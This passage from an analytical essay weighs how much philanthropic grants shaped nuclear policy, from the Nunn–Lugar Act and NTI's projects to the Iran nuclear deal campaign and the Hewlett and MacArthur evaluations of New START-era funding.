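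But several other things changed in those twelve days. Lugar joined, which made it easier for other Republicans to support the plan. The sponsors dropped the factory conversion and the officers' housing, and concentrated on weapons. They also offered the plan as an amendment that senators could debate and vote on, instead of adding it to a bill that both chambers had already passed. The senators also bargained. Carter and Perry write that the support at the breakfast was "not all of it motivated strictly by the problem at hand", and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about what the senators traded.

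The Harvard study still seems to have mattered. Nunn said in 1995 that it had "an astounding effect", and he had no obvious need to share the credit with a professor. A former member of Carter's staff told Sara Kutchesfahani, who wrote a 2010 doctoral thesis on the Act at University College London, that Carter had not gone to the meeting to sell any particular programme. The staff member said the study's early findings gave Congress the content for a response that Nunn already wanted. Nunn had made the case for months, and the study gave him details of the Soviet control system and an author who could answer questions about them. The staff member was a participant, but credited the study with less than Carnegie does.

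Hamburg also contributed by bringing the senators and experts together. One of Kutchesfahani's interviewees called him the "principal instigator" of the meeting on 19 November. The senators already knew the experts, though. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, an account of the people behind the programme, quotes Hamburg's recollection of a steering committee on the spread of nuclear weapons that "met regularly" and whose five members were Hamburg, Perry, Steinbruner, Nunn and Lugar. Nunn could have telephoned any of the others. Hamburg arranged a meeting in the right week, six days after the first plan failed and shortly before Congress went home for the year.

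The committee grew out of older grants. Besides its seminars for members of Congress, Carnegie had spent most of a decade funding working groups of American and Soviet scholars. These grants were not meant to prepare for a Soviet collapse, which the people involved did not expect. In 1988 Hamburg told Gorbachev that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century, and when he asked Nunn afterwards whether he had got carried away, Nunn thought he might have been a little optimistic.

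The long-term funding therefore paid for people who knew the Soviet arsenal and each other, and who could start on a new problem within weeks. Soskis found this the least documented of the three contributions and did not try to measure it. It may also have been the hardest to replace, because another donor could have financed a single study in the autumn of 1991, but nobody could have started a team then and had it ready by November.

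### What would have happened without the grants

Kutchesfahani argues that a network of American and Soviet experts persuaded Congress to see the aid as a matter of American security. In her account, the Soviet visitors did most to convey a sense of crisis, and the senators then used the American research to make their case. In 1999, Lugar likewise traced the Act to Russian warnings. Soskis doubts that the visitors supplied the security argument, because it was already common in the American research.

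The timing fits Soskis's view fairly well. Mikhailov made his plea about three weeks before Nunn and Aspin gave up on the first plan, so the Soviet warnings had not been enough to save it. But only a small group of senators had heard those warnings, and Mikhailov called on Lugar around the time of Carter's briefing. Kokoshin, another of the visitors, had belonged to Hamburg's network of scholars, so foundation grants may account for some of the trust the senators placed in him.

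Soskis concludes that without the grants, Nunn might have got a similar bill through with his own staff and knowledge, but almost certainly not as fast. Because the Soviet state was about to disappear, Soskis thinks the delay could have left some of its nuclear material unsecured.

The programme started slowly, and Nunn gave three reasons. The president's administration had not proposed the plan and was unenthusiastic about it. Congress had provided no new money, so the Pentagon had to cut something else to pay for each project. And the new governments in the former Soviet republics were too disorganised to take difficult decisions. A law passed a few months later, in the spring of 1992, would have met the same obstacles, and much of the early work might have happened at about the same time.

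There are two replies to this. The first is Nunn's argument that the law did some good before the Pentagon had spent much under it, because Russian officials could see that Washington cared about the weapons and that money was coming. The second is that Congress might not have passed the law in the spring, because voters disliked aid to Moscow and 1992 was an election year. If Congress would not have passed it after the end of November, the grants may have done more than speed things up.

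Carnegie also helped to widen the programme. In March 1992 it subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar and two other senators, with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. Afterwards the senators persuaded Bush to support more funding. They also won authority for factory conversion, environmental clean-up and officers' housing, all of which had been in the plan that failed in November.

Several people from the same circle went on to run the programme, including Perry, who had returned to the Pentagon, and Carter, the assistant secretary responsible for the work. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Defense gave awards to five members of the early team, including Laura Holgate, who had been Carter's assistant at Harvard; Jane Wales, who had run Carnegie's grants in this field; and Gloria Duffy, who negotiated the agreements with the four new states. Duffy has written in the Commonwealth Club's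 magazine that scholars on private grants conceived the whole approach in 1990 and 1991. Her account leaves out Nunn's earlier thinking, but it is a plausible description of how the details took shape.

### What the programme achieved

By December 2009, according to Lugar's figures, the programme had accounted for 7,514 nuclear warheads. It had also eliminated 768 intercontinental missiles, 498 missile sites, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines.

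Soskis and some of his sources write that the programme dismantled or eliminated the warheads. The Lugar Center's *Lugar Attends Pentagon Ceremony to Mark 25th Nunn-Lugar Anniversary* describes them as "deactivated" and gives a total of more than 7,600 by 2016. "Deactivated" is more accurate, because crews took the warheads off their missiles and moved them to guarded sites in Russia, where a warhead stays usable until someone takes it apart. Duffy's figure of more than 11,000 is higher because it includes warheads that the programme only helped to eliminate. The missiles and submarines are firmer evidence of what the programme achieved, because a scrapped submarine is hard to return to service.

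Some of these cuts would have happened anyway, because Moscow had already agreed to them under START and old missiles wear out. But Russia in the 1990s could hardly pay its weapons scientists, and American money made the cuts faster and more secure.

The clearest gain was that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed within four years to give up nuclear weapons. In 1995 Nunn asked how much Americans would pay for a weapon that could make three nuclear states disarm. Ukraine wanted guarantees as well as aid, and in 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, and many Ukrainians now regret the deal.

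American teams also removed material that was vulnerable to theft. In 1994 they flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for 20 to 30 bombs, out of Kazakhstan. In 1997 the United States bought 21 nuclear-capable MiG-29 aircraft from Moldova before another country could buy them.

The United States spent more than $15 billion on this work in 25 years, about 3,000 times MacArthur's last grant to Brookings. Some critics thought even the early spending was wasteful. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, a libertarian critique from the programme's early years, describes a Pentagon bureaucracy that had "done relatively little" and was spending money on officers' housing and factory conversion instead of warheads. The complaint was partly fair at the time, because the programme started slowly, but the later totals undercut most of it.

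The work in Russia did not last. As Russia grew richer, its government needed American money less and still disliked American inspectors. In 2013 it let the main agreement lapse in favour of a narrower one, and at the end of 2014, after seizing Crimea, it stopped most of the remaining joint work on guarding nuclear material. Support in Congress for sending money to Russia had also fallen, according to the Arms Control Association. The programme survived by moving elsewhere, and it now works with dozens of countries in Africa and Asia. By 2014 it was also training laboratory staff in security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2014).

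### A similar grant that failed

Carnegie tried again in the late 1990s by funding the Russian-American Nuclear Security Advisory Council, a small organisation that Kenneth Luongo, a former Energy Department official, had started in 1997. Luongo proposed helping Russia's closed nuclear cities, which even Russians could not enter without a permit, to replace weapons work with ordinary businesses. The Energy Department adopted his proposal as the Nuclear Cities Initiative. Carnegie gave the council about $768,000 in all.

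As with the Nunn–Lugar Act, the government had taken up an idea developed by privately funded experts. But the initiative created few jobs, and government auditors found in 2001 that most of the money had been spent on administration in the United States. Scientists who had spent their careers on bomb triggers had little to sell. Rising oil prices revived the Russian state, and its security services began to shut Americans out of the cities. In 2003 the two governments failed to agree on who would be liable for accidents, and the programme ended.

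Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Opening the Closed Cities of the Soviet Union* (2010) is unusually frank for a funder's own publication. It includes the view of Elena Sokova, a Russian-born specialist, that few of the scientists would have sold their knowledge. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thinks the contacts were worth the money because little seems to have leaked. But little may have leaked because few scientists were willing to sell, in which case the programme's supporters cannot take much credit. The experts had as much access to officials as Carter's team did in 1991, but by this time neither government badly wanted what they were offering.

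### A private organisation that acts

In 2000 the television magnate Ted Turner saw a news programme about the thousands of American and Russian warheads still ready for launch at short notice. He and Nunn, who had left the Senate, launched the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) on 8 January 2001. Turner wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and Nunn wanted practical steps, and they agreed that the organisation should fund action as well as ideas. NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, explains in its *2021 Annual Report* (2021) that the organisation develops a proposal, tests it on a small scale to show that it works, and then asks governments to extend it.

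Turner pledged $250 million in shares of the internet company AOL, and NTI planned to spend it all in five years. It committed about $35 million in the first year. Then the share price collapsed, and because NTI depended on one person's stock, it came close to shutting down before other donors stepped in. Carnegie had given nearly $4 million by 2011, and Nunn said that Carnegie's reputation had helped even more than its money.

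NTI's best known campaign began in January 2007, when Nunn, Perry, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz published a Wall Street Journal article calling for a world without nuclear weapons, an idea Shultz had opposed under Reagan. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, cited the article in a speech that year, and in April 2009 Obama made the goal official American policy. With Carnegie's support, NTI sent the four men abroad to meet foreign leaders, and similar groups of retired statesmen formed in other countries. An NTI official said of a 2009 G8 declaration, "We like to think that was a result" of these talks.

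Beckett's speech is good evidence that officials noticed the article, but there is much less evidence that the article changed any government's weapons plans. NTI had also long urged the five main nuclear powers to repeat Reagan's line that a nuclear war must never be fought. They did so together in January 2022. Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at using nuclear weapons.

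### Uranium from Vinča

The evidence that NTI made a difference is stronger in Serbia. The Vinča institute, near Belgrade, kept about 48 kilograms of fresh highly enriched uranium for a research reactor that had closed in the 1980s. That was enough for two and a half bombs, according to Carnegie's account. The uranium was poorly guarded, in a country that had just been through a decade of war. The American government wanted to move it to Russia and could pay for the transport.

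But the institute also had tonnes of spent fuel corroding in pools, and the Yugoslav authorities wanted help with that before they would part with the fresh uranium. American officials had money to keep bomb material from spreading but could not legally use it to clean up reactor waste. NTI offered $5 million to help clean up the spent fuel, the authorities agreed, and in August 2002 a heavily guarded convoy took the fresh uranium to the airport for a flight to Russia.

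The evidence that private money made a difference is stronger here than for the Nunn–Lugar research. The grant came before the result, and officials in both countries had said what was holding up the deal. The only real doubt is whether another government would have paid for the clean-up. One might have, but probably not that summer, and $5 million was a low price for permanently securing two bombs' worth of uranium. NTI covered a cost that the law had left out, for a government that already wanted the job done, so it did not have to persuade anyone that the material was dangerous.

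### A fuel bank that nobody has used

NTI's other large gift was more ambitious. The machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A country that wants to build these machines can argue that it needs its own fuel in case foreign suppliers cut it off for political reasons. A fuel reserve held by an international body for such emergencies would make that argument much weaker.

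In 2006 NTI pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a reserve of low-enriched uranium under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. NTI required governments to contribute another $100 million. About half of that came from the United States, and the rest came from the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed to host it. The first fuel arrived in October 2019, thirteen years after the pledge. The reserve holds about 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a large reactor.

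The matching condition worked as intended, since governments gave two dollars for each private dollar. It also forced them to decide whether they wanted the bank at all. It is less clear that private money was necessary. Russia opened its own reserve of about 120 tonnes under a 2010 agreement with the IAEA, at its own expense, so a fuel bank would have existed anyway, although one under Russian control would reassure fewer customers.

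No country appears to have drawn on the bank in Kazakhstan. Its supporters can fairly answer that insurance can be worthwhile even if it is never used. The commercial market for reactor fuel has worked well, and only a country that had lost its supply for political reasons could apply. A better test is whether any government gave up enrichment because the bank existed. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment by 2009, a decade before the bank received its first delivery, and did so mainly to get American nuclear technology. Iran, whose programme was the main worry when NTI made its pledge, went on enriching.

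## Talks with Iran and the campaign for the 2015 nuclear deal

From 2002 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for unofficial talks between influential Americans and Iranians. Their governments had had no diplomatic relations since April 1980, when Washington broke them off after the Islamic revolution and the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. When NTI made its fuel bank pledge in 2006, the participants were already discussing Iran's nuclear programme in private. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund later helped to finance Ploughshares' campaign for a negotiated settlement.

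On 14 July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and disabled a reactor that could have made plutonium. It also shipped tons of enriched uranium abroad and accepted much closer inspection. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done all this, and the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

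### Fourteen meetings

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund turned part of its security work towards relations with the Muslim world. It worked on the Iran talks with the United Nations Association of the USA, a citizens' group led by William Luers, a retired ambassador. Slim (2010) describes a year of preparation in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*. The Iranians wanted the association to organise the talks because it gave them a multilateral setting, and they wanted a Swedish peace research institute as neutral host. Each side chose its own team, and the Iranians asked the Americans not to bring Iranian-Americans.

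The first meeting took place in December 2002, less than a year after President George W. Bush called Iran part of an "axis of evil". The group had met 14 times by February 2008, mostly in Stockholm, and a core of participants from both countries came every time. The discussions usually began with domestic politics and moved on to Iraq, Afghanistan, Iranian support for Hizbullah and Hamas, and the nuclear programme.

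Between meetings the Americans briefed the State Department, the National Security Council and members of Congress, and often took officials' questions back to the Iranians. The Iranians said their own reports went to senior people in Tehran, including the Supreme Leader's office. The American organisers also regularly briefed Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. Mohammad Javad Zarif held that post until 2007, and in 2013 he became foreign minister and took charge of the nuclear negotiations.

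At first the Iranians were very reluctant to put anything in writing, but in January 2004 one of them proposed a joint paper, which the group finished in August 2005. It recommended a framework modelled on the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which China and the United States set out their disagreements side by side and agreed to improve relations anyway. Senior State Department officials discussed the paper with the American participants that September.

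By then the Iranian team was losing its access. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president in August 2005, and the Iranian participants were mostly academics with ties to his predecessor, Mohammad Khatami. They tried to recruit prominent conservatives, who refused. In September 2007 Iran's foreign minister told the organisers that Tehran was suspending all Track II talks while it reviewed its policy towards the United States. Two smaller meetings followed, and then the dialogue stopped.

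### How the fund judged its own project

Randa Slim was an adviser to the fund and based the review on the meeting reports and 11 interviews, mostly with people who had taken part or knew the project well. She credits the project with building trust between participants, producing the joint paper and improving the Americans' understanding of how power is divided in Tehran. One American said that the Bush administration had thought the regime was about to collapse, and that the group convinced key officials otherwise. Slim does not name those officials, and for most of this period the administration refused to negotiate unless Iran first stopped enriching uranium.

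The interviewees also explained why the talks had not achieved more. Hardliners in both capitals opposed contact, and the two governments were not negotiating, so the group had no negotiators to give its ideas to. The American team included experienced former diplomats who could meet senior officials, whereas the Iranians had little experience of negotiating with Westerners. The two societies also had few other exchanges that could have supported the dialogue.

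Slim suggested judging a dialogue held before official talks by whether the right people attend and can reach decision makers, whether they produce new ideas or an agenda, and whether they form a network that can act quickly when politics change. Slim also listed questions that a funder should keep asking, such as whether the participants still have influence and whether their ideas still reach officials. The funder should worry if the answer to any of them is no.

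By that standard, the fund should have worried in 2005, when Ahmadinejad was elected, but seven of the 14 meetings took place after his election. The fund co-moderated and took part in the talks as well as paying for them. This gave the talks prestige, but Slim warns that such a role can make it hard for a funder to leave. It also limited the fund's other grants, because the fund had to avoid projects that would damage its neutrality. However, one interviewee argued for keeping the group together in case politics changed, which happened in 2013.

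### The Iran Project and the official talks

In 2009 the American side became the Iran Project, a small organisation under the Foundation for a Civil Society. Luers led it with two other former ambassadors, Thomas Pickering and Frank Wisner, as well as the MIT nuclear expert Jim Walsh and Stephen Heintz, president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. According to the fund, which gave the project general support, the group wrote policy papers, held meetings for specialists and journalists, and met officials and members of Congress. The Philanthropy Roundtable, citing Bloomberg's reporting, puts the project's funding at $4.3 million.

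The group's most important idea was that Iran should enrich uranium on its own soil, in plants it would run jointly with other governments. Luers, Pickering and Walsh proposed this in the *New York Review of Books* in March 2008, when American policy was that Iran should not enrich at all. The 2015 agreement let Iran enrich under tight limits but left out joint ownership. Brodsky, a critic of the agreement, calls an Iran Project paper the blueprint that the Obama administration adopted.

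The resemblance is real, but the administration had its own reasons to give up on zero enrichment. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, and its leaders had refused for a decade to give up enrichment. That alone could have convinced officials that they would have to accept some enrichment. The Philanthropy Roundtable's claim that the deal "grew directly out of years of quiet activity" by the fund also leaves out what the two governments were doing.

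In *How the Iran deal happened* (2013), the Associated Press reported that American and Iranian officials had held secret, high-level talks for much of the previous year, which helped lead to the interim agreement of November 2013. The administration had hidden the talks even from Israel and America's negotiating partners until two months before the agreement. Oman, whose sultan was on good terms with both the United States and Iran, provided the channel, and senior American diplomats went there in March 2013. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency only in June, and Zarif was out of office until August, so the private talks cannot have opened the official channel through Zarif. The Americans did already know him when he took over the negotiations.

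Sanctions explain more of the timing. In 2012 the United States penalised banks that handled Iran's oil payments, and the European Union stopped buying the oil. Iran's exports fell by about half, and Rouhani campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted. In November 2013 John Kerry, Obama's second secretary of state, told Zarif that the administration would lead the push for more sanctions unless they reached a deal at once, according to The Forward's *How Great Satan and Axis of Evil Made Nice — and Cut Deal*.

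There were other unofficial contacts besides the fund's project. Pugwash ran its own American-Iranian dialogue, which may have included more Iranian conservatives but, in Slim's view, had less access to senior officials. The Asia Society's *Meet the Behind-the-Scenes Players in Current US-Iranian Nuclear Negotiations* describes the role of Suzanne DiMaggio, one of the society's vice-presidents, in unofficial communications.

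Heintz claims less for the grants than the critics do. In *Philanthropy and the Iran Nukes Deal*, an April 2015 interview, he compared them to acupuncture, in which small needles may change a larger system, and said that the dialogue would not have happened without philanthropy. He is probably right about the dialogue. The official talks would probably have begun anyway, since the fund had no role in the involvement of Oman's sultan, the sanctions or Rouhani's victory. The Iran Project more likely affected how well American officials understood the Iranians and how willing those officials were to compromise on enrichment.

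### A campaign with $12 million

The Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2016* describes a "five-year, $12 million campaign" for a diplomatic solution with Iran. The Philanthropy Roundtable puts the cost at $4 million and says the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for most of it. Inside Philanthropy's *With Help From Rockefeller Brothers, Ploughshares Pushes Better Ties with Iran* lists Rockefeller Brothers Fund grants of $1 million in 2012, $1 million in 2013 and $500,000 in March 2014. These total $2.5 million, which would be most of $4 million but only about a fifth of $12 million. The Hewlett Foundation also gave Ploughshares $1 million in 2014. Small donors contributed as well, and the Prospect Hill Foundation's *2015 Grants* lists $25,000 for the campaign as a matching challenge.

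US lobbying law affected which funders could pay for which parts of the campaign. Obama made the Iran deal as a political commitment that did not need the Senate's consent, so, unlike a treaty, it did not count as legislation while it was being negotiated. For much of the campaign, arguing for negotiations in newspapers or public meetings did not count as lobbying unless it involved taking a position on a bill. In May 2015, Congress passed a law giving itself a vote on any agreement. After that, asking senators to oppose a resolution against the deal was lobbying, so Ploughshares could earmark money for it but a private foundation could not.

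The Ploughshares Fund says it connected more than 85 organisations and 200 individuals, including arms control experts, former diplomats, peace groups, Jewish Americans and Iranian Americans. *REVEALED* (Lake, 2016), a column based on leaked emails from the network, dates the start of the network's campaign to 2011, before serious negotiations began. From late 2013, according to The Forward, a loose coalition coordinated its strategy and occasionally consulted the White House. By the summer of 2015 it met weekly in Ploughshares' Washington office to plan advertisements, letters and petitions.

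Ploughshares says it had funded about one-eighth of the members of its Iran strategy group at some point in the previous five years. The largest recipient was J Street, a liberal pro-Israel lobby, which with its education fund received $576,500 in 2015 to build Jewish support for the deal. The Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of foundations, cites Ploughshares' count of more than 800 opinion articles, over 350 letters to editors and nearly 230 editorials at critical moments. These figures measure the network's activity. Ploughshares counted articles by its allies as well as its grantees, and many of these writers would have written anyway.

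Ploughshares released extra money in the last months, and its supporters filled the town hall meetings that members of Congress held in August 2015. Ploughshares said its opponents spent far more. In one year the businessman Bernard Marcus gave nearly $11 million to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which wanted a tougher policy. Not all of that went to work on Iran, but it was almost as much as Ploughshares' whole campaign cost over five years.

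Supporters also needed far fewer votes than their opponents. Opponents needed 60 of the 100 senators to bring a resolution blocking the deal to a vote, and would then have needed two-thirds of each chamber, including 67 senators, to override Obama's veto. On 10 September 2015, 58 senators voted to go ahead, all 54 Republicans and four Democrats, so the resolution failed by two votes. Win Without War's *Coalition Applauds Senate for Defending Diplomacy* (2015) credited hundreds of thousands of Americans who had called, emailed or met their legislators.

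Ploughshares gives the administration and its allies in Congress most of the credit, but says that the network "helped make the difference between triumph and defeat". That is true only if at least nine of the 42 senators who supported the deal did so because of the campaign. Some Democrats decided late, but Obama, his cabinet and the party's leaders in Congress were also pressing them.

The campaign may have mattered more in the winter of 2013–14. A bill for new sanctions had 59 sponsors in the Senate, and Zarif had said new sanctions would kill the interim deal. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, never brought the bill to a vote. Obama had threatened to veto it, so here too the campaigners were helping a president who was already resisting it.

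### The echo chamber

In May 2016 the *New York Times Magazine* published David Samuels's profile of Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser. Rhodes said that the White House had tested who could carry its message and how to use "outside groups like Ploughshares, the Iran Project and whomever else". When Samuels asked about the many arms control experts who had supported the deal in the press, Rhodes answered, "We created an echo chamber," and added that the experts "were saying things that validated what we had given them to say".

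Critics took this as a confession. Lee Smith's *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber* argued that a charity had helped the state deceive the public, when civil society should hold the state to account. Smith also listed grants to think tanks, lobbies and a former Iranian nuclear negotiator at Princeton, and accused the network of treating every opponent as a liar or a warmonger. Michael Doran of the Hudson Institute made the case to a House committee, and his *White House Narratives on the Iran Nuclear Deal* described the White House operation as a campaign-style war room.

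The critics' best evidence concerned the press. An Associated Press story in the Press Herald reported that Ploughshares had given National Public Radio (NPR) $100,000 in 2015, and at least $700,000 over a decade. Every description of the grants to NPR since 2010 mentioned Iran. Ploughshares' president, Joseph Cirincione, spoke about the negotiations on NPR at least twice in 2015, and during one of those appearances NPR did not tell listeners that Ploughshares was a donor. A report on Ploughshares' website also said that earlier funding for reporters at *The Nation* and *Mother Jones* had not produced enough coverage. Smith asked why a group with a mission would fund journalism if it did not want to influence it.

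NPR's ombudsman, Elizabeth Jensen, reviewed 254 NPR news stories on the deal and reported the results in a column carried by KGOU, a member station. She rated 118 of the stories neutral. In the rest, 160 people spoke for the deal and 102 against. Jensen found no sign that the Ploughshares grant had influenced reporters, and critics of the deal in Congress had plenty of airtime. But NPR had interviewed many experts funded by Ploughshares without disclosing the funding. She advised NPR to consider refusing grants with such specific wording on controversial subjects. According to Poynter (2018), NPR later began to disclose sensitive grants in related stories.

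The charge of one-sided expertise came from a Ploughshares grantee, David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, which did technical work on Iran's programme. The institute had belonged to an email list that Ploughshares sponsored. In a 2014 report that Smith quotes, it complained that discussion on the list "too often devolved into poor analysis" and said its staff had left after failing to improve it. The report also criticised three organisations for their accounts of an extension to the interim agreement. They said that Iran would turn more of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent into reactor fuel, but did not say how much of it had not been made into fuel. This mattered because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to make it usable in a bomb.

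Ploughshares replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it had promoted negotiations long before Obama took office, and that it opposed his $1 trillion plan to renew American nuclear weapons. It also pointed to the range of its grantees, which included Albright's institute and RAND. Suzanne Maloney of Brookings wrote that Samuels had never substantiated the claim that officials deceived the public. Brookings had received Ploughshares money, so Maloney was not disinterested, but others also noted that Samuels had opposed the negotiations.

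The leaked emails that Lake presented as an exposure support part of Ploughshares' defence, because people who were already campaigning for a deal in 2011 did not get their opinions from Rhodes in 2015. The White House and the network wanted the same thing and shared arguments, as political allies usually do. The critics had a stronger case about disclosure, because listeners could not take into account a donor they had not heard of. They also had a stronger case about the email list, where people who already agreed seem to have stopped checking each other's work.

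Smith also doubted that Ploughshares had been as powerful as Rhodes suggested. He wrote that presidents usually get their way in foreign affairs, and that the group's angry replies to the press were perhaps best seen as fundraising.

### The end of the deal

The campaign needed only 34 senators to protect a presidential veto, and the Senate had 46 Democrats and allied independents. Ploughshares therefore had little reason to spend money persuading Republicans, and much of the coalition was on the left. This was a sensible way to win the September 2015 vote, but it left the deal without support among Republicans, who won the presidency in 2016. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel the agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

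Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had complained as a congressman that NPR would not interview him about the deal. NPR told the Associated Press that it had no record of his requests, but later confirmed to Jensen that it had booked him and then cancelled. Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Joe Biden tried to restore the agreement and failed.

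Support from both parties had helped the Nunn–Lugar programme survive several changes of president, though such support does not protect an agreement for ever. Republican presidents also left the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved by large majorities, but those treaties had lasted about thirty years, while the Iran deal lasted less than three. New START, which needed Republican votes in 2010, survived Trump's first term.

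It is hard to say whether donors could have won Republican support for the Iran deal. The Iran Project's former ambassadors had served presidents of both parties and briefed members of both, but no Republican senator voted for the deal. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had spoken against it to Congress in March 2015. If no grant could have changed this, the donors had to choose between a fragile agreement and none. The agreement kept Iran's programme under strict limits for more than three years, which has some value even though the limits on enrichment were due to last until 2031. But critics argue that lifting sanctions gave Iran tens of billions of dollars, some of which it could spend on the war in Syria.

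In its 2016 report, written after Trump's election, Ploughshares promised to defend the deal and warned that he had threatened to rip it up. Later, after what Cirincione called a narrow escape from war, it gave $390,000 to six organisations. Some of the money went to groups that exist mainly to lobby, such as MoveOn.org Civic Action, as Ploughshares reported in *$400,000 in Emergency Grants to Promote Peace and Security*.

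In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States then bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran stopped letting IAEA inspectors into the damaged sites. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities, and Iran tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the Gulf's oil. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), the two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April and on 18 June signed a memorandum on ending the war. They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate over the nuclear programme and sanctions, but the deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement.

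On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported Trump's clearest sign yet that diplomacy might prevent another round of fighting. Three days later, Trump said the United States did not need a deal. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that Iran would talk if Washington was sincere.

Neither war destroyed the nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the IAEA reported in November that vehicles were regularly moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency asked for access as soon as possible to find out how much is there.

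## Hewlett's and MacArthur's time-limited programmes and the life of New START

Ploughshares had run a campaign similar to its Iran deal campaign in 2010, when it coordinated the groups that wanted the Senate to approve New START, the treaty that Obama and Medvedev had signed that April. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation helped to pay for that work. Hewlett later hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate its nuclear grants, and MacArthur hired the same firm to evaluate its own. The foundations paid for these studies, but the evaluators had neither made nor received the grants.

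### The campaign for New START

Hewlett started its Nuclear Security Initiative in 2008, the year after Nunn, Perry, Kissinger and Shultz called for a world without nuclear weapons. It meant to leave the field eventually but set no date. According to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), Hewlett made 128 grants totalling $24.7 million over seven years. More than half the money went to five organisations, including $4.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment, $3.3 million to Ploughshares and $3 million to Stanford.

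People in the field told the consultants that funders had previously paid mostly for research, and that groups published reports whether or not anyone in government was considering the subject. Hewlett gave more to advocates, paid ReThink Media to help grantees with publicity, and regularly brought funders and grantees together to plan. Unlike most nuclear funders, it also gave general support. One grantee used it to employ a half-time press officer, who recruited other organisations to the New START campaign. The lobbying rules allowed general support but barred Hewlett from earmarking money for the Senate campaign.

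The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010. The treaty needed two-thirds of those voting, or 65 senators, so it would have failed if seven supporters had voted the other way. Every Democrat voted for it, so the campaign decided the outcome only if it won over at least seven of the 13 Republicans who voted yes.

Those Republicans had other reasons to support the treaty. Obama had promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Military leaders wanted the treaty, Lugar argued for it in the Senate, and five Republican former secretaries of state, including Kissinger and Shultz, endorsed it in the Washington Post.

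ORS Impact thought it unlikely that Hewlett's money was the only reason for the vote, but its interviewees described the new style of campaigning as fundamental. Of the 35 interviewees, 26 were grantees, other funders, or Hewlett's own staff and advisers. Many of them did not know that Hewlett had paid Ploughshares to coordinate the campaign, so they were not simply flattering a donor. But many had worked on the campaign themselves, which gave them good reason to think well of it. The grants' most likely effect was to give wavering Republicans more support at home for a vote they already had reasons to cast.

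### A hundred targets

Hewlett set itself more than 100 policy targets, from agreements within NATO to Senate approval of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Its programme officers judged that over 80 percent of grants had met their targets. ORS Impact doubted that the foundation could learn much from this figure, because grantees who admitted failure risked losing their next grant. Hewlett also kept approval of the treaty as a target after it was clear that the Senate would not consider it.

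Some of the grants paid for work that nobody else was funding, and that work produced results. The Carnegie Endowment persuaded the companies that export nuclear power plants to adopt a code of conduct on safety and the spread of weapons. In Turkey, Hewlett helped an independent research centre become a source of advice to the government on nuclear power. Interviewees called the results in Turkey and Brazil "huge", but the work there was also the most vulnerable to the loss of funding when Hewlett made its last grants in 2014.

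Hewlett had worked closely with other funders for years and then left without consulting them. Those funders told ORS Impact that the exit was "abrupt and opaque". Hewlett had always called the programme temporary, but its partners do not seem to have taken this seriously.

### MacArthur's goal for 2030

In 2015 MacArthur announced a few large, time-limited programmes, which it called Big Bets. One of them, Nuclear Challenges, aimed to end production and eliminate the world's stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, at least one of which is needed to build a nuclear weapon.

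The foundation expected its grants for research, unofficial dialogues and training to give officials better ideas and keep rival governments in contact. This would help to stabilise what it called the nuclear regime, meaning the treaties, institutions and habits that restrain nuclear weapons. With the regime stable by 2025, governments could negotiate an agreement on weapons material by 2030. After Trump's election, the board approved more money for defending existing treaties but kept the same final goal.

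Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, evaluated the programme for ORS Impact. They counted 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. They interviewed grantees, officials and outside experts, surveyed grantees and other funders, and read grant reports. They also commissioned a study of what members of Congress said in public about nuclear weapons and a scorecard of members' actions on nuclear legislation over six successive Congresses. They had no comparison group and acknowledged that it was hard to separate the effect of MacArthur's grants from other influences.

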